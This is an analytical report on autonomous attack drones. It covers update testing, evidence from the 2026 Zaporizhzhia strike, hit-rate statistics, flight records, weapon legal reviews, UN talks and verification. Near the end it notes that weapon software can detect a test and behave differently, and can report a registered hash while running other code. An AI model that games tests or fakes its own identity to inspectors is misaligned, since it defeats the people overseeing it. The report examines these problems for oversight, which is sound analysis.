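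### Updates in wartime

Retesting a new version of the software properly may take longer than that version stays in use. Suppose a team can fly 20 independent trials a day. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 15 days, and ruling out 0.1% takes about five months. If the developers release a new version every three weeks, the team has only six days to use each version after it passes the 1% test, and can't finish the 0.1% test before the next release. Hellander told TecnoAndroid that the lasting advantage would come from an even faster pace, with several new versions released within a single day or operation.

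The case for fast updates is quite strong. Scaleout acknowledges that a fixed model gets worse as it meets new conditions, camouflage or types of target. If an army waits five months for test results, even excellent evidence may describe conditions that have since changed. But the updated model might also be worse than the old one in some way that nobody has had time to discover.

Hellander's own procedure is more cautious than that pace suggests. He told TechRadar that small drones typically only run their models in flight, while retraining happens on the ground. A person labels the new images, and the developers test the new model against a benchmark. Before an operator approves it, they can also run it in shadow mode, in which it processes live images alongside the current model but controls nothing. Shadow mode is an easy way to test the model in real conditions, and it can run every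 day. But it has the same weakness as recorded film, because the new model never steers. A person also has to work out which model was right when the two disagree.

A model that learns during the mission would bypass all of this. Hellander said that uncontrolled retraining in mid-mission "creates serious assurance problems", and that a disconnected unit keeps using its last approved model. But the company's brochure says that a drone that loses its signal "continues learning" and merges its updates when it reconnects. This may mean only that the drone collects images for later training, but the brochure also says that units train independently while disconnected. If the model does change in flight, the version that chooses the target will be untested, and neither its hash nor its signature will match the approved one. For a weapon that attacks without a link, the sensible rule is to freeze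 the model before launch.

Between missions, an army could decide what a new software version is allowed to do based on how well it has been tested. Automatic tests could run overnight on every image and simulated flight that an earlier version got wrong. A version that passed could start with target lock, where a pilot still chooses the object, and with small areas and short deadlines. It could select targets after losing its link only once it had completed enough live trials. The army would still be sending partly tested software into combat, but the pilot would make the choice that the tests had not yet covered.

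## What attacks, accidents and wreckage reveal

Engineers on a test range know the drone's orders and can film what it does, but after a real attack, investigators usually have to infer both from a crater, a few witnesses and whatever hardware survived. Few attacks by weapons that pick their own targets have left outsiders even that much evidence. The best documented is probably a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

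### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The strike killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026) reconstructed it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. They told him that Russian operators had programmed a Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular petrol station, and that once it was close, its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

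Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, without reaching the tanks. The words "most likely" suggest that investigators inferred the drone's choice of target from the list of objects it could recognise. The wreckage would look the same if the drone had hit the wall before its camera found any tanks.

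On the day of the attack, however, the head of the regional administration announced two deaths and nine injuries and said the drone had struck the station's grounds, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. An AI-generated database entry, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), still records the drone as having struck the station. Anyone who used that entry to estimate how often such drones reach their targets would wrongly count this attack as a success.

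### What the wreckage supports

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons investigators believe nobody was flying the drone that killed three people. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The recovered drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers capable of running recognition software, but no antennas.

A missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. But it doesn't show that the drone selected a target, because drones without a pilot, such as Gerans, can also fly to a fixed point. The evidence for target selection comes from the computer's unencrypted memory. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they had found terrain images for navigation, and code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

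Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia identified the model. Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Ukrainian officials are the only source for the radio silence, the terrain images and the target list, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

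Reports also differ on where the computers came from. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider says they were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. A computer from another flight can show what this type of drone was built to do, but not which settings the operators chose on 6 July.

The officials' account is still quite plausible. Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and that Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Giving a laboratory outside Ukraine an exact copy of the memory would make the case much stronger.

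### Testing the strike against each limit

An area limit would not have prevented these deaths, because the operators had sent the drone to the place where people died. Any region that included the station and its approach would probably also have included the apartment building. Even if the operators had allowed impacts only on the station's forecourt, a monitor that predicted an impact there would have let the attack continue, and the drone would still have hit the wall it had failed to clear.

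A limit on the number of attacks would not have helped either, since the drone exploded only once. A time limit might have helped if it had confined the attack to an hour when few people were outside. The drone struck in the afternoon, and none of the accounts mentions a time limit.

The drone broke the limit on targets, because it exploded against a wall and not a propane tank. However, the immediate failure was in flying, and the stored target list would be the same however well the recogniser worked. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. That training makes its performance in a real street even harder to judge from its files.

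The most useful limit would probably have been an arming condition that kept the warhead safe until the drone had found a permitted target and predicted an impact on it. The drone might then have hit the wall without exploding. Falling debris could still have hurt someone, but there would have been no blast or shrapnel. The accounts don't describe when the warhead armed or whether the drone had any fallback action. Tom's Hardware reports that the city has now put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This makes the missing information about a fallback more important, because a drone that finds no tank is still carrying explosives over the city.

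Even a drone that stayed within every limit would have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station, and might have killed more people. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at pumps and tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If only civilians were using the station, the order to attack it was unlawful, and verification can't correct that because it only checks whether a weapon stays within the limits its operator set.

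The strike also can't show whether autonomous drones are more dangerous to civilians than piloted ones. *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) quotes the acting mayor's count of 54 strikes on Zaporizhzhia's petrol stations and four deaths in the 24 days to 27 July. If her count includes 6 July, as the dates suggest, a single strike caused three of the four deaths. The count doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, and the total is so small that one crash near a group of people can account for most of it.

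### The freighter *Jagvivek*

Weapons hit the wrong object long before they used machine learning. On 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile without explosives at a hulk. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* and killed a crewman. The Navy said the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path for its seeker to guide on that ship (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1*, 1988).

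The fullest account is in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The jet launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships. The Navy had announced four days earlier that it would be using the range, which covered several thousand square miles. It said the freighter was in restricted waters. The freighter's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said range staff had given him a course and told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the area. Both statements could be true if he had left a smaller danger zone but was still inside the range.

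The missile stayed inside the closed area, flew during the exercise and made one attack, so it met the limits on place, time and number. It also hit a ship, which was apparently the only criterion its seeker applied. The exercise had neither a search area small enough to contain only the hulk nor a reliable check that no other ship was in the larger area. A Navy spokesman said that crews normally survey the area before firing, and that he would find it hard to believe they hadn't done so that day.

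At the reported speed of about 1,100 kilometres an hour, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 105 kilometres in under six minutes. A freighter doing an assumed 28 kilometres an hour moves less than 3 kilometres in that time. The *Jagvivek* was therefore already close to the point of impact when the jet fired. The Navy's picture of the area was already wrong at that point, so a shorter flight would not have helped.

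The U.S. Navy promised an inquiry into the *Jagvivek* incident. Its archived list of public records, *JAG Manual Investigations*, includes a 1992 case in which an American carrier fired missiles at a Turkish ship, but no case on the *Jagvivek*. The inquiry may have reached findings that the Navy published elsewhere or never released.

In 2016 a Taiwanese patrol boat launched an anti-ship missile by mistake, without anyone having chosen a target. DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) reported that it flew about 75 kilometres and killed the skipper of a fishing boat. Naval officials suggested in Taipei Times' *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* that the fishing boat's electronic signals had drawn the missile's radar guidance, and said that the missile passed through the boat without exploding because its fuse was designed for metal hulls. The fuse acted as a crude check on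 the target, but only after the missile had hit the boat.

### Operation Spiderweb and other claims

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used lorries to bring drones secretly within reach of Russian air bases. According to UNIAN, Ukraine claims the drones hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine also says that drones that lost their signal flew on, with warheads that activated on detecting a target. If so, they had the kind of arming condition that might have saved lives in Zaporizhzhia.

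The total of 41 doesn't show how well that condition worked, because it combines aircraft hit by piloted drones with any hit by drones flying alone. UNIAN's account omits how many drones lost their signal and what became of each one. Satellite photographs can show a burnt bomber, but not whether a pilot was still watching when the drone hit it. Targets are also easy to select at an air base, because parked bombers don't move and few civilian objects nearby look like them. False alarms are therefore much less of a problem there than among 200 civilian vehicles.

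Other claims have even less support. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and attacked without human input. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, which leaves open the possibility of earlier, undocumented deaths.

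### What a hit rate counts

Success rates for target lock in the field, such as the rise from 10–20% to 70–80% that CSIS reported, depend heavily on what people count as an attempt.

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with target lock. Forty fail before their pilots can lock onto a target, and 48 of the other 60 hit. The unit could report a success rate of 80% of locks or 48% of launches. If 20 of every 100 ordinary drones hit, target lock makes attacks 4 times as effective by the first rate and 2.4 times by the second. The second is the fair comparison, because the ordinary drones' 20% also counts those that failed early. Even that comparison is fair only if both groups have similar targets, pilots and jamming.

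Stories from the front are more vivid but support weaker conclusions. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot sent to attack an enemy drone team after a colleague had tried twice with ordinary quadcopters. If an AI-guided drone succeeded after two ordinary ones had failed, that would be weak evidence that it was better. Even if all three drones were equally good and exactly one attack succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the AI-guided one.

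Choosing which videos to release can distort a hit rate even more. If 40 of 100 attacks hit, and a unit publishes half of its hits but only one in 20 of its misses, the public sees 20 hits and 3 misses, an apparent hit rate of 87%, although every video is genuine.

### Why the evidence is thin

A weapon that works as intended usually destroys its own computer, so intact computers tend to come from drones that failed to explode, as some did in Zaporizhzhia. These drones probably carry the same stored files as the rest of their batch, but they are less reliable evidence of performance, because whatever stopped the warhead may also have affected the flight.

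The evidence is also split between enemies, because only the side that launched the drone knows its orders, while the other side usually has the wreckage and the witnesses. If a drone without a link crashes in a field, its operators may never learn what happened, and whoever finds the pieces may not know that it had a target. Both sides can easily leave such a flight out of their counts.

Each side also has reasons to publish selectively. Ukraine benefits from showing that a Russian autonomous drone killed civilians, and has less reason to publicise mistakes by its own drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country had tested autonomous systems in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody died, since Ukrainian investigators can't visit the sites and Russia controls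 what information is released.

Investigators were also lucky that the Zaporizhzhia computers had no encryption. A manufacturer that reads the news coverage will probably encrypt the next version.

### Records worth keeping

The operator's unit can keep a copy of the mission file at the launch site without adding anything to the drone. The copy shows the area, deadline, number of attacks and target the operator set, and the software version they were set for. Someone could rewrite the copy after a bad strike, so before launch the unit should send a separate headquarters a hash of the file, which doesn't reveal the limits.

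The file doesn't show what the drone did, but the drone could send a short log just before impact. If it records its time, position, attack count and link state ten times a second, using 40 bytes each time, fifteen seconds of flight takes 6,000 bytes. Adding a compressed camera image of 20,000 bytes brings the message to 26,000 bytes, which takes about two seconds to send at 100,000 bits a second. If the last entry is from one second before impact and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the log omits the final 28 metres.

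Sending the log is harder after communications loss, though outgoing signals may still get through, or a nearby aircraft may be able to relay it. Armies may object that transmitting reveals the drone's position, but this matters less when the drone is two seconds from detonating. A drone without an antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, can't send anything.

A protected recorder, similar to an airliner's, could store the whole flight, including the last second. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry from the middle leaves a trace. But the recorder has to survive the warhead, and it usually lands on the enemy's side. Whoever recovers it there can't read encrypted data without the key, but can learn how the weapon works if the data aren't encrypted. This difficulty is one reason for proposals that states check one another's records. Recovering the recorder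 is much easier in tests with an inert warhead.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission file with a hash sent before launch | Which limits the operator set | Whether the drone kept them |
| Log sent before impact | When and how often the drone attacked, and where it estimated it was | Its true position and its last moments |
| Final camera image | What was in front of the drone | People out of view, and whether the pilot had marked that object |
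| Protected recorder | The drone's own data for the whole flight | Its true position, and everything if nobody recovers the recorder |
| Wreckage and impact site | Where the drone hit, and often what it hit | What the operator had ordered |

Investigators need more than one of these records because a log contains only the drone's own estimates. If a false satellite signal leads the drone out of the quarry, the log will still place it inside, and only the crater's location will reveal the error. A log entry of "tank, 0.95" also repeats any mistake the recogniser made, but an image lets a person check whether the object was a tractor.

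An army could also keep a list of every launch, which needs no new equipment. Suppose 100 drones lose their link and attack alone. The unit later confirms that 60 hit a permitted target and 2 hit something else, but never learns what happened to the other 38. The share that hit something else is then between 2% and 40%. If the unit left out the 38 unknown flights, it would report about 3%.

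## Who reviews the evidence, and what states have agreed

Trial results, proofs and flight records protect people only if someone with the authority to reject the weapon reads them. That person usually works for the government that wants to use the weapon. International law requires most governments to review new weapons but lets them keep the results secret.

### The legal review of a new weapon

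Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own rules.

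A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. An ordinary explosive charge on a drone rarely raises new problems on the first two questions. Whether users can direct the drone is much harder to judge, because after communications loss it depends on software.

The review concerns the weapon's normal or expected use. For a drone that attacks without a link, developers would have to describe that use and supply evidence for it:

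| What the reviewer has to find out | Evidence the developers could supply |
|---|---|
| Can the drone attack something no human chose? | The link-loss table and the results of a search through every sequence of events |
| Will it keep to its area and deadline? | The proof of the monitor, with measured position errors |
| How often does it hit the wrong object? | Wrong strikes per encounter with each kind of civilian object, and the number of flights, days and places |
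| What happens when it aborts? | Trials of the fallback action, including how often disarming fails |
| Does the evidence describe this drone? | The hash of the tested software and a list of the stated conditions |

Article 36 doesn't mention any of this evidence, and a lawyer could finish a review without most of it. The law also sets no maximum rate of wrong strikes, and a single figure for the drone would be misleading. In the earlier example, 51% of a recogniser's alarms were false in an area with 200 civilian vehicles, but only 10% in a small area around a reported target.

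The reviewer therefore can't sensibly approve or reject such a drone without saying where and how an army may use it. An approval might cover only small areas around targets that someone has seen within the last few minutes. The drone's software should then refuse any mission file that exceeds those limits, so that compliance doesn't depend on tired operators remembering a condition in a legal memo.

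It is also unclear how much equipment a review has to cover. The UN expert group's September 2026 report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could bring sensors and analysis software under Article 36 merely because they can contribute to an attack. Reviewing every sensor in an army would be impractical. A sensible review would cover any component whose output the weapon uses without a human checking it, such as a program that writes target descriptions for drones.

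### When an update needs a new review

Lawyers developed weapon reviews for weapons like shells, which don't change after an army buys them, but a drone's recogniser may change every few weeks. Under the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. But developers often can't tell whether a new recogniser will have such an impact until they have tested it.

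Small changes can also add up. Suppose a recogniser misclassifies 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, and each of ten updates raises that rate by a tenth of its previous value. No single update looks significant, but together they raise the rate to 2.6%. In the area with two targets and 200 civilian vehicles, the share of alarms that are false would rise from 51% to about 73%. Reviewers should compare each new version with the last one they approved, not the one just before it.

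Under one practical rule, every new recogniser or tracker would be tested, but lawyers would review the weapon again only if errors on any protected class of object increased or the army wanted to use it in new conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical software that learns from data. It can approve a plan for future changes, and the maker then has to apply again only for changes outside the plan. Errors are harder to detect in weapons, though, because an army often can't find out what its drone hit, while a hospital can usually discover later that a diagnosis was wrong.

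States haven't settled when and how they should review modified systems. According to the United Nations transcript of a September meeting, the United States said the expert group had needed more time to agree on this. France listed such reviews among the subjects missing from the group's report.

### Approval in the United States and Britain

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a policy decision to the legal review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures make it substantially different from the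 approved version.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against incoming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
- systems that apply non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, such as jammers.

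A drone with target lock and no ability to select targets is therefore exempt from senior approval, although it still needs testing and a legal review. The exemption seems reasonable while the lock holds, but senior officials will never have seen how often the lock slips to another object. The defensive exemptions do not cover a drone that selects a target after communications loss, because nobody can supervise it then. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval but not the legal review.

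The three officials depend on other people's tests. The military service that wants a weapon usually runs most of those tests, so in 1983 Congress created the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to check whether the tests are adequate and realistic. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

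Some of that work may well have been duplicated. But independent checks are especially useful for autonomous weapons, because an outsider can point out that a series of perfect strikes on a range with no civilian vehicles doesn't show whether the weapon would avoid hitting a bus. The office still has a legal duty to report on the largest programmes before full production. Cheap drones may cost too little to qualify, so officials would have to choose to put them under its oversight.

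Britain published its procedure in 2016 as *UK Weapon Reviews*. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre examine a weapon at several points between the first concept and its entry into service. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, which is prudent for equipment that may last for decades. The ministry doesn't normally publish the outcome of a review, so outsiders can't check whether the lawyers asked for good evidence.

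Early reviews matter because lawyers can ask for a separate arming device while designers can still add one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made a broader point at a March 2026 event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It argued that states put the conditions for lawful use into practice during procurement, when they carry out reviews and assurance and specify how humans and machines will interact.

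### What happened to the UN text on testing

The December 2025 draft also asked states to test these weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use, and to reduce bias in their data. Another clause required states to have effective ways of investigating possible violations of the law. Most of the testing and review measures used the word "should". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, asked for them to be made binding.

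By July the draft had become stricter. According to the ICRC, it called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and for target identification, selection and engagement that were adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability and explainability. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it does that consistently. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct the events and data that led to a strike, and explainability lets them find out why the software chose that target.

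According to the United Nations transcript, one delegate argued in the debate on the testing clause that these systems' limitations and possible biases meant they had to be tested in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. That is a good reason for the clause, since testing a drone only on predictable ranges does not test how it handles distribution shift.

According to Human Rights Watch, the report adopted in September no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. France said that it also omits the technical characteristics of tests, the practical side of accountability, and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still referring to a clause on those limits a few hours before adoption, so other states may have cut or weakened it at the end. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the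 last minute.

The chair told the September meeting that the remaining risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is much weaker than requiring reliability, because a developer can understand a drone's effects well even if it hits the wrong vehicle half the time. The report keeps a prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but it contains little to help a reviewer determine whether a particular drone can comply.

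The text was never binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, but its wording matters because many states wanted to use it as the starting point for a treaty. States that want the four terms back will now need the agreement of the governments that removed them.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to choose the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

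The convention works by consensus, so supporters kept weakening their proposal to win over opponents. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes through the last night. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, but his account of the wording is specific. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

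At the end of the talks, states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold replied, in effect, that the United States and Russia could each veto one. Both are right, because the mandate allows a treaty but requires every member state to accept it.

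### The case for new rules and the case against

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It argues that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that people can't control a weapon whose effects they can't foresee. Austria added that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Supporters also fear that armies will field these weapons so widely that nobody can regulate them later.

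The Associated Press report illustrated the ICRC's concern by comparing an autonomous weapon with a bullet, which has a predictable path. Nobody can predict exactly where one bullet will land, but tests show how far bullets usually stray, and most land near the point of aim. Tests can also measure how often a recogniser picks the wrong object, but its mistakes can occur anywhere in the search area, and the error rate can change as soon as the surroundings do. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would therefore need to specify which behaviour must be predictable, how accurately, and in what conditions, or each state could declare its own drones predictable.

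Opponents of new rules say that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepted that humans must have control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. India was open to further talks but worried that new rules could stigmatise new technology or ignore countries' different security situations.

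The United States prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters. It has also resisted international oversight of military AI more broadly. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a related UN resolution because the resolution might lead towards a system of global governance. At the September meeting, the United States asked for more time to explain how existing law applies and suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practices.

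Türkiye, which exports armed drones, stated its position before the September adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the text creates no new legal standards and doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that states should carry out legal reviews only under their own obligations, and that nothing requires them to share source code or training data. The point about constant control is hard to dispute, since torpedoes aren't under constant human control either. But without constant control, the preset limits matter more, and a state that refuses to share its code needs another way to convince others that its weapons stay within them.

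Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, whoever or whatever steers the weapon. It has almost no rules on the evidence an army needs before it trusts a drone to fly alone, and Article 36 doesn't bind several of the states that make such drones. National rules can fill this gap, but a government can change them on its own.

The convention contains a precedent for a precise technical rule. Its protocol on landmines, as amended in 1996, requires certain anti-personnel mines to destroy or deactivate themselves. At most one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. By joining the protocol, states including the United States and Russia accepted numerical reliability limits for a weapon that acts without an operator, as a drone does after communications loss. Demonstrating the one-in-1,000 figure with 95% confidence takes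 about 3,000 trials without a failure. A similar limit for drones could cap how often they fail to disarm after a deadline. A limit on wrong strikes would be much harder to write, because their rate depends on the surroundings.

### Could one state check another's drones?

BTW Media reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which countries support responsible military AI but fear that their enemies won't follow the same rules. Verification could reduce that fear, and it works fairly well for missile silos, which satellites can count. But satellites can't distinguish a drone with target lock from one that selects its own targets, because the two may differ only in their software. Inspectors could examine that software, but its owners could replace it soon after the inspection. Disclosing how a recogniser works would also help an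 enemy fool it.

Sealed records avoid some of these difficulties. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record each engagement, deposit a hash of the record with a treaty body, and open selected records on request. Suppose an army has hashes on deposit for 1,000 records, 50 of which show a weapon exceeding its limits. If inspectors open 50 records at random, they have about a 93% chance of finding at least one violation while seeing only 5% of the records.

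A plain hash could reveal a secret mission, though. Suppose a mission file holds only the centre of a circle, a deadline and a number of attacks. An enemy who knows the format could list a million possible centres in a ten-kilometre square, 1,440 deadlines (one for each minute of a day) and three numbers of attacks. A good graphics processor can hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations in seconds and look for a match. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it and keeping the number secret until inspectors open the record.

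A more serious objection is that the army could write a false record and then hash it. The hash would still match, so inspectors would have to compare the record with the impact site, which the enemy usually controls in wartime. Enemy control of the site is less of a weakness than it seems, because both sides would have to keep their accounts consistent with facts that each can partly check.

The army could also leave out embarrassing flights. A register of serial numbers, marked on several parts of each drone, would make this riskier. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones but registers only 900, and the enemy recovers 20 readable serial numbers from wreckage. If those 20 are a random sample, there is about an 88% chance that at least one is missing from the register. The accused army could claim that its enemy forged the number. To counter that claim, a treaty body could require each mark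 to include a secret code that only the manufacturer could produce and only the treaty body could check.

Software versions could also go into a register. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI systems, each tied to an identified legal person, and checking their actions against legal rules as they run. Most of the proposal concerns companies, but its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. They argue that rules written by the organisation using an AI system can limit what the system does without establishing who authorised it. For a drone, registration could at least connect each software version to a responsible officer.

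A drone that has lost its link can't consult such a register, so cancelling a permission there would not affect a drone already flying alone. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and they include an analysis of possible attackers and real-world testing among the open questions. These gaps are serious for weapons because an enemy army would be outside the framework and could attack it.

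A registered version also proves little unless the drone is running it. If inspectors query the drone for its software's hash, unregistered software can be written to return the registered hash. A separate chip could measure the software at start-up and sign the result, but the inspected state probably built the chip. That state would be reluctant to install a foreign chip in its weapons, since it might contain a hidden way to disable them.

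Inspectors could instead choose drones at random from a warehouse and fly them on a neutral range, without seeing the code. If all 59 drones in a sample of 59 stayed inside their area, the inspectors could rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. However, software can detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Inspectors can make a test harder to detect by varying the place and the mission, but the owners could still load different software afterwards.

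Some limits could be built into hardware, which takes longer than software to change in secret. States might agree on an arming device with a fixed timer that disarms the warhead 60 seconds after the drone loses its link. Inspectors could open a few devices chosen at random and compare them with a sealed reference copy, without seeing the camera or the target-recognition system. The timer would leave enough time for a short attack on a target already locked, but not for a long search. An army that wanted its drones to search for an hour without a link would refuse to sign. Even an army that signed could build a different arming device in another factory.
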